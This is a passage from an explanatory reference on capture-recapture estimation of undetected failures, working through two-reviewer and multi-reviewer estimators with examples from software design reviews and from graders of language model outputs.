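# Capture–recapture estimates of the failures that every reviewer missed

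## How overlap between reviewers reveals what both missed

Capture–recapture is a family of statistical methods for estimating the size of a population that nobody can count in full. Biologists developed it for wild animals. They catch some, mark them and release them, then make a second catch and estimate the whole population from the share of that catch that is marked. The same arithmetic applies to misprints in a book, defects in a program or harmful outputs from a language model, as long as at least two reviewers search the same material separately. A reviewer is anyone or anything that searches for failures, such as a software inspector, a log, or a person or model that grades another model's outputs. A failure is any single item the search is meant to find. Each reviewer corresponds to one trapping session, and a failure that two reviewers both find corresponds to a marked animal caught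 again.

Capture–recapture is needed because reviewers overlook so much. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, cite a literature review in which software inspections found on average only 57% of the defects in code and design documents. A second reviewer helps, but the two reviewers' combined list still gives only a lower limit on the real total. The real total exceeds that limit by the missed count, the number of real failures that no reviewer found.

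Safety testers can use overlap to judge how many failures their graders missed. Suppose two graders mark each of 1,000 language model outputs as harmful or not, and between them catch 50 harmful ones. They have caught failures in 5% of the outputs, but if both missed another 10, the model's actual failure rate is 6%. The gap matters more when a tester compares two models, because a model whose failures are harder to spot will look safer than it is. Overlap offers a partial check on this, since graders who catch a smaller share of the failures also tend to have fewer in common.

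The standard two-sample estimate is named after C. G. Johannes Petersen, who studied marked fish in Denmark in the 1890s, and Frederick Lincoln of the US Bureau of Biological Survey. In *Calculating Waterfowl Abundance on the Basis of Banding Returns*, Lincoln (1930) reasoned that if hunters sent back the bands of 12% of 5,000 banded ducks, and shot about 5 million ducks in all that season, the continent held about 42 million. Petersen's share of the credit is doubtful. In *Who captures the marks for the Petersen estimator?*, Goudie and Goudie (2007) examine the claim that he never used the estimator. In *Small Sample Inference for Two-way Capture-Recapture Experiments*, Rivest and Yauck (2023) report that Lecren, who reviewed the experiment's history in 1965, credited the estimator to the biologist Knut Dahl (1917) and to Lincoln (1930).

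The mathematician George Pólya popularized the version with reviewers in place of traps in a one-page note, *Probabilities in Proofreading* (Polya, 1976). He asked how many misprints remain in a book after two proofreaders have read it independently. Readers soon pointed out in letters that the answer was not new, tracing it to a 1949 paper on counting births and deaths and to an exercise in a standard probability textbook (Cut-the-Knot, *Proofreading Example*).

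### The two-by-two table

Let reviewer A find 40 failures and reviewer B find 30, with 20 failures on both lists. Then 20 failures are on A's list alone and 10 on B's alone, which makes 50 distinct failures. Every real failure belongs in one of four cells:

| | B found it | B missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A found it | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| A missed it | 10 | unknown | unknown |
| Total | 30 | unknown | unknown |

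The cell where both missed is the missed count. To fill it in, treat A's list as a test for B. It holds 40 real failures that A collected without B's help, and B found 20 of them, or half. If B finds the same share of A's failures as of all failures, then B found half of everything. B found 30, so the total is 60, and 60 less the 50 already in hand leaves about 10 that both reviewers missed. In general:

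Lincoln–Petersen estimate = (A's count × B's count) ÷ number both found = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Starting from B's failures gives the same total. A found 20 of B's 30 failures, or two thirds, and the 40 failures A found in all are two thirds of 60. These shares, two thirds for A and half for B, estimate each reviewer's detection probability, the chance that the reviewer finds a given failure. They can also be used to check the answer. A misses a third of the failures and B misses half, so both should miss a sixth of the 60, or 10.

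Polya got there with expected values. If the book contains M misprints and the proofreaders notice any given one with probabilities p and q, then on average they notice Mp and Mq misprints, and Mpq in common. Multiply the first two quantities, divide by the third, and both probabilities cancel, leaving M. Subtracting what the proofreaders found gives a formula for the missed count alone:

missed count = (only A × only B) ÷ both = 20 × 10 ÷ 20 = 10

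El-Emam and Laitenberger reach the same formula through the odds ratio, a measure of association between two reviewers' findings. It is the product of the "both" and "neither" cells divided by the product of the other two. An odds ratio of 1 means that the reviewers are independent, and a value above 1 means that they tend to find and miss the same failures. Setting it to 1 and solving for the "neither" cell gives 10 again. This derivation makes the main assumption explicit, because somebody has to choose a value for the odds ratio before they can calculate the "neither" cell.

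The estimate does not require A and B to be equally good, and in the example A is clearly the better reviewer. For the same two counts of 40 and 30, the estimate depends only on the overlap. With 12 failures in common, the estimated total would be 100, and both reviewers would have missed 42. With 28 in common, both would have missed about one.

### The Chapman estimate and its margin of error

Because the overlap sits in the denominator, luck does not cancel out evenly. If chance had given A and B five fewer matches, 15 instead of 20, the estimate would have risen by 20, to 80. Five more matches would have lowered it by only 12, to 48. Over many repetitions the Lincoln–Petersen estimate therefore comes out too high on average, and the error is worst when counts are small. In 1951 the statistician D. G. Chapman proposed a correction that adds one to each count and takes one off at the end:

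Chapman estimate = (40 + 1) × (30 + 1) ÷ (20 + 1) − 1 = 59.5

Chapman's correction lowers the missed count slightly, from 10 to 9.5. According to *Two-way capture-recapture methods with emphasis on the bootstrap* (Sangnawakij, Lerdsuwansri and colleagues, 2026), it removes the bias completely if the two reviewers' counts add up to at least the true total. Otherwise it leaves a slight undercount that shrinks as the overlap grows. El-Emam and Laitenberger tested six estimators on simulated two-person code inspections, covering 48 combinations of inspector skill and defect difficulty. Chapman's was the best of the six at leading to the right decision about whether to inspect a document again.

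An estimate from one pair of reviewers needs a margin of error. Write a and b for the two reviewers' counts and m for the number both found. The usual variance of the Chapman estimate is

variance = (a + 1)(b + 1)(a − m)(b − m) ÷ [(m + 1)² (m + 2)]

In the example, the variance is 41 × 31 × 20 × 10 ÷ (441 × 22), or about 26.2, and its square root, the standard error, is about 5.1. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 49.5 to 69.6.

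The lower end cannot be right, because the reviewers have already found 50 distinct failures. The formula gives a symmetric interval, but the estimate's sampling distribution is skewed. Schwarz (2025), in *The Petersen-Estimator (and much more) for Two-Sample Capture-Recapture Studies*, advises against this interval for standard use, adding that the standard error rises and falls with the estimate. When the estimate is too low, the standard error therefore tends to be too small as well, which makes the interval too narrow.

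A better interval starts from the 50 failures already found and applies the uncertainty to the missed count. Rivest and Yauck give one such formula, from earlier work by Mauricio Sadinle. It adds half a unit to each of the three known cells, estimates the missed count from those, and then multiplies and divides that estimate by a common factor instead of adding and subtracting a margin. For the 40/30/20 example, the factor is about 2.9 and the interval runs from 53.2 to 79.6, which is wider than 59.5 give or take 10. It implies that both reviewers missed between 3 and 30 failures, a tenfold range, even though they found most of the failures and agreed on 20. The total can therefore look fairly precise when the missed count, which is what a tester cares about, is very uncertain.

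The difference also appears in real data. Sangnawakij and colleagues compared two Cambodian newspapers' reports of suicides in 2012. One newspaper reported 106, the other 64, and only 12 appeared in both. That makes 158 distinct cases, while the Chapman estimate of the total is 534, with a symmetric interval from 300 to 769. They also computed intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing thousands of artificial tables that resemble the real one and repeating the estimate on each. The version that fills in the missing cell before drawing gave 360 to 941. In their simulations, its coverage (the share of repeated trials in which an interval contains the true total) was also closer to the nominal level than the symmetric interval's.

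### When reviewers have little or nothing in common

With no overlap the Lincoln–Petersen estimate calls for a division by zero. One of Polya's readers raised this at the time, as Cut-the-Knot reports, and offered a variant that divides by the overlap plus one, which is the same as Chapman's missed count. So a number always comes out. Whether it is worth anything is another matter, as the example shows if A still finds 40 and B still finds 30 but the number in common changes:

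| Both found | Distinct failures found | Lincoln–Petersen | Chapman | Standard error of Chapman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | undefined | 1,270 | 873 |
| 1 | 69 | 1,200 | 634.5 | 346 |
| 2 | 68 | 600 | 422.7 | 194 |
| 5 | 65 | 240 | 210.8 | 66 |
| 10 | 60 | 120 | 114.5 | 23 |
| 20 | 50 | 60 | 59.5 | 5.1 |

At the top of the table, going from no overlap to an overlap of one halves the Chapman estimate, a difference of hundreds of failures, and the symmetric interval reaches below zero in both rows. If A and B each describe a failure, the decision about whether they describe the same one affects the estimate more than anything else in the data. An overlap of zero may mean that there are a great many failures and each reviewer has seen a small fraction of them, or that the two reviewers were looking for different things.

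Schwarz repeats an old recommendation from fisheries research to aim for more than seven recaptures, which makes it very likely that the bias left in Chapman's formula is under 2%. Precision requires more matches. The relative standard error is roughly one over the square root of the number of matches, so an interval of plus or minus 50% needs about 16 matches, plus or minus 25% needs 64, and plus or minus 10% needs 400. This rule overstates the error when the reviewers find a large share of what exists. For the 20 matches in the example, it predicts a relative error of 22%, but the actual figure is about 9%. The rule is about right when each reviewer finds only a small share, and in that case seven matches give an imprecise estimate. Rivest and Yauck reanalysed a study of ants with 642 distinct animals and seven recaptures, and their interval ran from about 5,400 to 21,400. They judged that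 the recaptures had added little information, because the upper end was close to where their starting assumptions alone would have put it.

Rare failures reach this limit quickly. If two graders each catch half of 20 harmful outputs, they will have only five in common on average.

### What the estimate takes for granted

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies capture–recapture methods to deaths in the Gaza conflict, lists the classical assumptions: a closed population, equal capture probabilities, independent captures and no errors of identification. For reviewers, it helps to split the last assumption in two, because failing to recognise that two reports describe the same failure and reporting something that is not a failure have different remedies.

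A closed population is a fixed set of failures, so both reviewers have to search the same version of the same material. For a language model, they have to review the same stored outputs, because two graders who each draw fresh answers to the same prompts are searching different populations. If failures drop out at random between the two readings, regardless of whether A had found them, the estimate still gives the number present at the first reading, as Schwarz shows for fish that die or leave. But repairing A's findings before B starts makes the estimate too high. Suppose that in the example somebody first fixes 20 of the 40 failures A found. B, who still finds half of the remaining failures, now finds 20, 10 of them on A's list, and the estimate rises to 80, although the true total was 60 when A read.

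Matching reviewers' findings is harder than matching captured animals. Biologists can identify a duck by its numbered band, but two inspectors may describe one defect in different words, or one of them may combine two defects in a single report. If whoever compares the lists overlooks two of the 20 true matches, the overlap falls to 18, the estimated total rises to 66.7 and the estimated number missed rises from 10 to nearly 15. Two false matches would instead lower the number missed to 6.5. This problem doesn't arise when the unit is a whole output with an identifier, as it usually is in grading, but it does when a tester wants to count kinds of failure. Berenberg and Bagrow (2018), in *Inferring the size of the causal universe*, had the same problem when they used the overlap between collections of short written phrases to estimate how many causes and effects people recognise. They had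 a language model turn each phrase into a vector and treated two phrases as the same item when the similarity of their vectors exceeded 0.95. Estimates made this way depend partly on the threshold chosen.

The method also assumes that everything on the lists is real. If a reviewer reports a failure that isn't one, this false flag adds to that reviewer's count but seldom to the overlap, so it inflates the estimated total. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, compared a text search with a complete and correct index of an AI-written computer proof. They found that 81.8% of the search's hits were genuine, and the estimate was 1.22 times the true total (1/0.818).

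Independence means that B's chance of finding a given failure is the same whether or not A found it. Keeping the reviewers and their notes separate is an obvious precaution, but it may not be enough for two graders built on the same model, which can share blind spots without communicating. A violation of this assumption is called dependence. Usually, dependent reviewers tend to find the same failures, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If reviewers instead split the work, with one reading for security and the other for style, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. A large overlap is not in itself a sign of dependence, because two good reviewers will find many of the same failures simply by each finding most of them.

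The remaining assumption is about how easy the failures are to find. Some are easier than others for every reviewer, which is called uneven detectability. Textbook lists of assumptions often rule this out by requiring equal capture probabilities, but Schwarz points out that it is enough for all failures to be equally visible to one of the two reviewers. Suppose B has a 50% chance of finding any failure, obvious or obscure. Even if A's list consists almost entirely of obvious ones, B will still find half of it, just as B finds half of all the other failures. The estimate depends on the share of A's list that B finds, and that share is still correct.

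In principle, a tester could arrange this by giving B a random half of the outputs and enough time to catch every failure in them, but then the tester could estimate the total from B's half alone. Ordinary reviewing doesn't guarantee this. If the same failures are hard for both A and B to catch, the estimate is too low, and it excludes failures that neither could ever see.

The table cannot show whether independence or equal visibility has failed. The model fits three unknowns, the total and the two detection probabilities, to three counts, so the fit is always perfect. If A and B had missed 40 failures instead of 10, with an odds ratio of 4 between them, they could still have listed 40 and 30 failures with 20 in common, and the estimated total would still be 60. A wider confidence interval would not protect against this, because, as Schwarz notes, such intervals reflect only sampling error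 and not error from failed assumptions.

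## Bell Labs design reviews: the first use in software inspection

Software engineers first tried the method with planted defects in place of reviewer A's list. In 1972 Harlan Mills of IBM proposed planting known defects in a program before testing it, then using the share that the tester found to estimate how many real defects remained. If the tester finds half of the planted defects, the tester has presumably found half of the real ones too.

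Rudner's *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, gives the example of a program with 80 real defects and 20 planted ones. The tester finds 25 defects, 6 planted and 19 real. Since 6 is 30% of the planted defects, the 19 should be about 30% of the real ones, which gives an estimate of 63. If the tester had found 5 planted defects and 20 real ones, the estimate would have been 80, so swapping one planted defect for a real one raises it by about 17. In *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (1981), Duran and Wiorkowski showed how to put correct confidence limits on Mills's estimate.

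Confidence limits allow for luck of that kind, but the main objection to planting is that planted defects may be too easy to find. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) cites the argument of John Musa and co-authors that they are much easier to find than natural ones. In that case the tester finds too large a share of them and the estimate comes out too low. Suppose the tester finds half of the 20 planted defects but only a quarter of the 80 real ones. The estimate is then 20 × 20 ÷ 10 = 40, half the true number. In principle, one could correct for this by assuming a ratio between the two detection rates. *Sensitivity-Analysis and Estimating Number-of-Faults in Removal Debugging* (Yip et al., 1999) warns that a wrong ratio seriously biases the result. Nobody can measure the ratio directly without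 knowing how many real defects there are. A safety tester who slips known harmful outputs into a grader's batch has the same problem. If the planted outputs are more blatant than the model's own, the grader will seem more thorough than they are.

With a second tester, nobody has to create artificial defects that resemble natural ones. Briand and colleagues credit this step to S. L. Basin, who in 1973 treated the first tester's findings as the marked animals. Rudner credits M. Hyman, a colleague at the time, who suggested it in an internal memorandum. Rudner recognized that the estimate would be too high if the two testers were "fishing in different waters", and too low if some defects were hard for both to find. Testers also correct defects as they go, which can introduce new defects or, if they correct the same one in different ways, leave two different programs. Rudner assumed that neither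 would happen.

### Thirteen review meetings

Corrections are not a problem in document reviews, because nobody changes the text until everyone has read it. In *Estimating Software Fault Content Before Coding*, Eick, Loader and colleagues (1992) applied capture–recapture to design reviews at AT&T, the parent company of Bell Labs. In these reviews, engineers check the plan for a piece of software before anyone writes the code. Each reviewer searched the design alone before the group met, and these separate searches supplied the data for the estimate. The meeting could not have supplied it, because once one reviewer has described a defect aloud, the others can no longer find it independently.

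Eick and colleagues reported on 13 meetings. Reviewers found from about 15 to about 200 defects per meeting, with most meetings producing between 20 and 50. The full record of such a review is a grid with a row for each defect and a column for each reviewer, showing who found what. Their estimate requires the number of defects each reviewer found and the total number of distinct defects found, both of which can be counted from the grid.

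The Bell Labs model gives each reviewer a separate detection probability, which is the same for every defect. One reviewer may find 60% of the defects and another 20%. Biologists call this model Mt, with t for time, because in trapping studies the chance of a capture changes from day to day. Small mammals, for instance, tend to stay in when it rains. With two reviewers, the model gives the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, but design reviews usually have more than two.

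For several reviewers, let N be the true total, S the number of distinct defects found, and n₁, n₂ and so on the reviewers' separate counts. Reviewer 1 finds a share n₁/N of the defects and misses a share 1 − n₁/N. If the reviewers work independently, multiplying these missed shares gives the share that all of them missed. That share must also equal 1 − S/N, because S is everything that anyone found. Therefore:

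1 − S/N = (1 − n₁/N) × (1 − n₂/N) × (1 − n₃/N) × …

Suppose three reviewers found 20, 15 and 12 defects, 30 of them distinct. Multiplying out the brackets and cancelling leaves a quadratic equation, 17N² − 720N + 3,600 = 0. One root is 5.8, which is impossible because the reviewers have already found 30 defects. The other is 36.56, so they missed between six and seven. With that total, the reviewers' detection probabilities are 55%, 41% and 33%, so all three should miss 0.45 × 0.59 × 0.67, or about 18%, of the defects. This is 6.6 defects, which agrees with the solution.

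As with two reviewers, the estimate depends heavily on the overlap. The three counts add up to 47, but 17 of the findings were repeats, leaving 30 distinct defects. If only 12 had been repeats, there would have been 35 distinct defects and an estimated total of 54.5, with nearly 20 missed.

A third reviewer also allows a partial check on the model, which always fits two reviewers' counts perfectly. Three reviewers give seven counts, one for each combination of people who could have found a defect, and the model has only four unknowns. In the example, the reviewers who found 20 and 15 defects should have about eight in common. If they have 14 in common, something is wrong with the model. But a good fit doesn't prove that the model is right, because some kinds of dependence can't be detected from the seven counts.

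Eick and colleagues had no design whose true number of defects they knew, so they asked the reviewers whether the estimates seemed plausible. The reviewers' intuition agreed with the model. When the estimate was low, they also thought the design had few defects. This is some evidence that the estimates ranked the designs sensibly, but little evidence that they were high enough, because reviewers form their impressions from the same reading that produces the counts. If a whole group overlooks a kind of defect, the estimate will be too low and the group will find it plausible. Intuition can still be useful. Briand and colleagues cite a later study in which reviewers estimated what share of the defects they had found, and the median error was zero.

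### Sorting defects by how visible they are

In *Assessing software designs using capture-recapture methods* (1993), Vander Wiel and Votta, two of the 1992 paper's five authors, simulated reviews that broke the assumptions behind two estimators. Simulation let them set the true number of defects and compare each estimate with it. The first estimator was the maximum likelihood estimator for the model in which all defects are equally visible. It chooses the total that makes the observed findings most probable, and in practice it comes very close to solving the equation above. The second was the jackknife, which biologists had designed for animals that differ in how easy they are to catch. It works from the number of defects found by exactly one reviewer, by exactly two, and so on.

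In the simulation, maximum likelihood generally did better than the jackknife, even though reviewers often describe defects as easy or hard to find, which might be expected to favor the jackknife. Maximum likelihood could still perform poorly, but its results became satisfactory once Vander Wiel and Votta sorted the defects into a few classes of similar visibility. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) later found that most evaluations recommended the jackknife, including tests on real documents with known defect totals.

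Rudner had already suggested sorting in 1977, with an invented example that shows why it helps. Two testers search a program with 2,000 defects, and anyone can tell on sight how hard a given defect was to find:

| Class | First tester | Second tester | Both | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 400 | 480 | 160 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Medium | 60 | 100 | 10 | 600 | 600 |
| Hard | 40 | 0 | 0 | none | 200 |
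| All, unsorted | 500 | 580 | 170 | 1,706 | 2,000 |

If the defects are not sorted by difficulty, the estimate is almost 300 too low. Easy defects make up 60% of the program's defects but 80% of the first tester's list, so the second tester finds 34% of the list but only 29% of all the defects. The estimate is too low because it applies the 34% to the whole program. Within the easy class and within the medium class, the second tester finds the same share of the list as of all the defects, so both estimates are exactly right.

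Sorting cannot produce an estimate for the hard class, because the second tester found nothing in it and there is no overlap to work from. Rudner got around this by assuming that the tester already knows what share of a program's defects are hard. If the share is 10%, the 1,800 easy and medium defects are 90% of the total, so the total is again 2,000. Without that knowledge, the tester has to keep searching until enough hard defects turn up. Each class also has smaller counts than the whole, so its estimate is less precise. In most of the AT&T reviews, with 20 to 50 defects found, even two or three classes would have left few matches in each.

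Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, proposed two rules, which they called filters, for using the review data to assign defects to classes. The percentage filter puts defects that more than a chosen percentage of the reviewers found into one class and the rest into another. The extreme filter puts all the defects that exactly one reviewer found into a separate class. The experimenters then estimate the number of defects in each class separately and add the results.

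They tested the filters on a text with 38 planted grammar and spelling errors, so they knew the true total. Without a filter, the estimate was too low. A percentage filter set at 40% brought it closer, but it was still too low, and the extreme filter made it too high.

The extreme filter went wrong because defects that only one reviewer found have no overlap by definition, so the equation has no finite solution. Any total for that class must be based on something other than overlap, and Wohlin and colleagues used an experience factor, a parameter based on earlier reviews.

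The 40% filter also has a less obvious flaw. It sorts defects by how many reviewers found them rather than by how visible they were, so a fairly visible defect that most reviewers happened to miss is classed as obscure. If six independent reviewers each find 30% of 100 equally visible defects, they will find 88 distinct defects on average, and the unsorted equation gives exactly 100, the correct total. The 40% filter puts defects found by one or two reviewers in one class and the rest in the other, which gives estimates of about 93 and 26, or 119 in total. The filter therefore raises the estimate even when all the defects are equally visible. Some of its success on the planted errors may have come from this upward error offsetting the usual undercount, and there is no reason to expect the two to offset each other equally well on another document.

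Runeson and Wohlin (1998), in *An Experimental Evaluation of an Experience-Based Capture-Recapture Method*, relied more on experience by setting the extreme filter's parameters from earlier data. They tested it on reviews of C programs with between 16 and 35 defects each. The estimates were significantly better than those from maximum likelihood without a filter. The method requires past reviews of similar material with known defect totals.

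### Deciding whether to review again

The estimates were meant to help decide whether a document needed another review. Briand and colleagues describe three simpler ways of deciding. The reviewers can decide for themselves at the end of the meeting, but then others cannot easily see their reasons. A manager can compare the number of defects found with the historical average, taking an unusually high number as a sign of a bad document and an unusually low one as a sign of a bad review. This works only if documents are all about equally defective, because a careless review of a bad document may find an average number of defects. Finally, a company can set upper and lower limits on the number of defects found per page or per line, but this tempts reviewers to stop once they have found an acceptable number.

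An estimate based on overlap can distinguish cases that these counts cannot. The three reviewers who found 20, 15 and 12 defects found 30 distinct ones between them, about 82% of the estimated total. Suppose three others read a document of the same length and find 13, 12 and 10, again with 30 distinct defects in all. They have only 5 repeats instead of 17, so the equation gives an estimated total of 77, of which they found 39% and missed 47 defects. A manager who went by the number of defects found would treat the two documents alike, but one who used the estimates would send the second back.

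To decide whether a design needs another review, the manager only needs an estimate that falls on the right side of a threshold. An overestimate leads to an unnecessary review, while an underestimate lets a defective design go forward to coding. When some defects are harder to find than others, the estimate tends to be too low. Ahrefors and colleagues proposed a review process with explicit decision points based on capture–recapture estimates. They also concluded that, after more than ten years of research, most software engineering studies had evaluated the estimators, and the field still needed experience applying them.

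## NASA requirements documents: when some defects are harder to see

A short calculation shows how large the undercount is when some failures are harder than others for every reviewer to find. Suppose a language model has produced 100 harmful outputs, and two equally good graders read them separately. Fifty of the outputs are blatant, and each grader has an 80% chance of catching any one of them. The other fifty are subtle, and each grader's chance is only 20%. On average, their findings look like this:

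| | B found it | B missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A found it | 34 | 16 | 50 |
| A missed it | 16 | 34 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Of the 34 outputs that both graders catch, 32 are blatant (50 × 0.8 × 0.8) and two are subtle (50 × 0.2 × 0.2). The Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is 50 × 50 ÷ 34, or 73.5. Together the graders catch 66 distinct outputs, so the estimated number missed is 7.5, but they actually miss 34. The estimated total is about a quarter too low, and the estimated number missed is more than three quarters too low.

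As in Rudner's invented example, easy failures are overrepresented on A's list, so B catches 68% of that list but only 50% of all the harmful outputs.

### The size of the undercount

To put this in general terms, let p be the chance that a reviewer finds a given failure. It varies from one failure to the next but is the same for both reviewers. Each reviewer finds N × (mean of p) failures on average, where N is the true total. Both find N × (mean of p²), and the mean of a square equals the square of the mean plus the variance. Uneven visibility therefore adds N times the variance to the overlap, even though the reviewers work independently. Dividing the product of the two counts by this larger overlap gives

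estimate ≈ N ÷ (1 + CV²)

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of p divided by its mean. For the two graders the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.3, so the CV is 0.6 and the estimate is 100 ÷ 1.36, or 73.5 again.

Because the CV is a ratio, training that raises every detection probability in the same proportion doesn't change the estimated total. If the graders go from catching 80% of blatant outputs and 20% of subtle ones to catching 96% and 24%, they find 71 distinct outputs instead of 66. The estimated total is still 73.5, so the estimated number missed falls to 2.5, while the actual number is 29. The estimate improves only if the graders get better at catching subtle outputs relative to blatant ones.

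The same ratio appears in surveys that recruit people through their acquaintances, where a person's chance of entering each sample is proportional to how many contacts they have. *Analysis of a capture-recapture estimator for the size of populations* (2011) shows that the Lincoln–Petersen estimate works when people have similar numbers of contacts but can be far too low when the numbers vary widely. Surveys can ask people how many contacts they have, but reviewers have no similar way to find out how visible a harmful output is.

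Two reviewers need not find the same things easy. If a is A's chance of finding a given failure and b is B's, the general formula is

estimate ≈ N ÷ [1 + covariance of a and b ÷ (mean of a × mean of b)]

The covariance is the mean of a × b minus the product of the two means. It is positive when the same failures are hard for both reviewers, which makes the estimate too low. It is zero when either reviewer finds all failures equally easy, so one such reviewer is enough for an accurate estimate.

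The covariance is negative when specialists have opposite strengths. Suppose A catches 80% of 50 security defects and 20% of 50 style defects, while B does the reverse. Each finds 50 defects, but only 16 are the same, so the estimated total is 50 × 50 ÷ 16, or about 156. Together they have missed 16 defects, but the estimate implies they missed 72. A tester who gives graders different instructions so that together they catch more defects will therefore tend to overestimate how many remain.

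### Failures that almost nobody can find

A failure that no reviewer can see adds one to the true total and nothing to any of the three known cells. Three quite different populations would, on average, give the two graders exactly the same findings:

| Harmful outputs | Found by both | Found by one | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73.5, all with a 68% chance | 34 | 32 | 7.5 |
| 50 with an 80% chance, 50 with 20% | 34 | 32 | 34 |
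| The same 100, plus 100 with no chance | 34 | 32 | 134 |

The formula still holds in the last row, where the CV² is 1.72 and 200 ÷ 2.72 is 73.5. But it can't be used to correct the estimate, because calculating the CV requires the detection probabilities of the failures that nobody found. The same table can also arise when the graders are equally good and the outputs equally visible, if the graders tend to miss the same ones.

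Adding reviewers adds cells to the table of who found which defects, but it does not remove the problem. As *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* points out, the classical models for uneven detectability use only the pattern of overlaps to estimate how much visibility varies. Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, cite a 2003 result by Link that simple models can fit the observed counts almost identically yet give completely different estimates of how many individuals went unobserved.

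Johndrow and co-authors show that failures that are merely very hard to find can also make the estimate unreliable. Suppose we knew, for each failure on the combined list, the chance that at least one reviewer would find it. A failure with a 25% chance would count as four, itself and three similar ones that everybody missed. Adding up these weights gives the right total on average. But a failure with a 1% chance counts as 100 if somebody finds it and as zero otherwise. If the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean squared error of this estimate is infinite. Real reviewers have to estimate the chances too, so they cannot expect to do better.

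The paper's remedy is to estimate only the number of failures whose chance of being found by at least one reviewer exceeds a threshold α. If there are M such failures, the mean squared error of the weighted total is at most M × (1/α − 1). For 100 failures, the typical error is no more than 30 with a threshold of 10%, and no more than 10 with a threshold of 50%. In Johndrow and colleagues' simulations, estimates of this smaller number were often closer to the full total than direct estimates of the full total, because they varied much less.

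The chance that at least one of the two graders catches an output is 96% for a blatant output and 36% for a subtle one. With a threshold of 50%, the target would be only the 50 blatant outputs. A tester could defend that number, as long as readers of the safety report know that it excludes the subtle outputs.

### The jackknife

When some failures are harder to find than others, the usual methods are the jackknife and an estimate named after the statistician Anne Chao. Both use the number of failures that only one reviewer found, on the reasoning that the failures nobody found probably resemble these.

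The jackknife estimates the total from how quickly the list grows as reviewers join. In the example, one grader catches 50 outputs and two catch 66. Burnham and Overton, who developed the method in 1978 to estimate animal populations, assumed that the number still missing is inversely proportional to the number of reviewers, so two graders should miss half as many as one. Under that assumption, the 16 outputs the second grader added are half of what the first missed. Another 16 remain, and the estimated total is 82.

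For any number of reviewers, with S distinct failures found, the formula is

first-order jackknife = S + (reviewers − 1) ÷ reviewers × failures found by exactly one reviewer

which here is 66 + ½ × 32 = 82. This is nearer to 100 than 73.5 but still well short. The assumption about shrinking gaps predicts that a third grader would bring the list to 71, when in fact it would reach 74, because the subtle outputs turn up more steadily than the rule allows. Higher-order versions also use the failures that two, three or more reviewers found.

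With two reviewers, the jackknife estimate can't exceed one and a half times the number of distinct failures they found, because it adds at most half that number, even when their lists don't overlap. If the pair finds less than two thirds of the failures, the estimate will always be too low. Higher-order versions don't help, since with two reviewers the second-order formula is the same as the first-order one.

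### Chao's lower bound

Chao's estimate also uses the number of failures that exactly two reviewers found. In the form that Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, give for repeated samples, the missed count is at least

(reviewers − 1) ÷ reviewers × (found by exactly one)² ÷ (2 × found by exactly two)

For the two graders, this is ½ × 32² ÷ (2 × 34), or 7.5, and the estimated total is 73.5. The result matches the Lincoln–Petersen estimate because the graders each caught the same number. When one reviewer finds more than the other, Chao's estimate is slightly higher. In the 40/30/20 example from the start of this reference, it is 61.25, compared with 60 for Lincoln–Petersen.

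The reason that it is a lower bound is easiest to see with two reviewers. A failure with detection probability p has a chance p² of being found by both, (1 − p)² of being missed by both, and p(1 − p) of being found by A alone. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a general rule about sums of products, implies that

(expected missed by both) × (expected found by both) ≥ (expected found by A alone)²

In the example, 34 × 34 is 1,156 and 16² is 256. Dividing 256 by the 34 failures found by both gives 7.5, the lowest the missed count could be on average. The two sides are equal only if every failure is equally visible, and then the average missed count equals this bound. Otherwise it is higher, with no upper limit. The bound of 7.5 holds for all three populations in the table.

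The guarantee holds only on average. In a single review, luck can push the estimate above the true total, most of all when few failures have been found exactly twice. If three reviewers find 12 failures once and only one failure twice, the formula adds 48 to the list. One more failure found twice would halve that to 24. The bound also requires any given failure to be equally visible to all reviewers. This isn't true of the security and style specialists, and for them the formula gives a minimum of 72 missing defects when the real number is 16. Chao's original version left out the first factor. This makes little difference with 40 trapping sessions, but with two reviewers it doubles the addition, giving the graders a total of 81.

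More graders with the same abilities would bring all three estimates closer to 100, though at different speeds. The table below uses average counts, and its third column is the estimate from the Bell Labs equation, which treats all failures as equally visible:

| Graders | Distinct outputs found | Equal visibility | Chao | First-order jackknife |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.0 | 73.5 | 73.5 | 82.0 |
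| 3 | 74.0 | 77.5 | 82.0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | 79.4 | 81.2 | 91.0 | 95.8 |
| 6 | 86.9 | 87.4 | 99.3 | 103.3 |

With six graders, the equal-visibility estimate is that they missed about half an output, when they actually missed 13. The estimate is so low because the graders caught the blatant outputs repeatedly, which under this model implies that the search is almost complete. Chao's estimate is within one of the true number. The jackknife estimate is slightly too high, which can happen because it isn't derived as a bound. These figures come from one invented mixture of blatant and subtle outputs and would change with a different mixture, so it is more useful to compare the estimates on real documents.

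### Eight documents with known defects

Briand and colleagues made that comparison with inspections of requirements documents, which describe what software must do. The data came from experiments that Victor Basili and colleagues had run at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in 1994 and 1995 to compare ways of reading such documents. The inspectors were software professionals, 12 in the first experiment and 13 in the second, and each worked alone. Briand and colleagues used only the sessions in which inspectors read in their usual way, without a prescribed technique.

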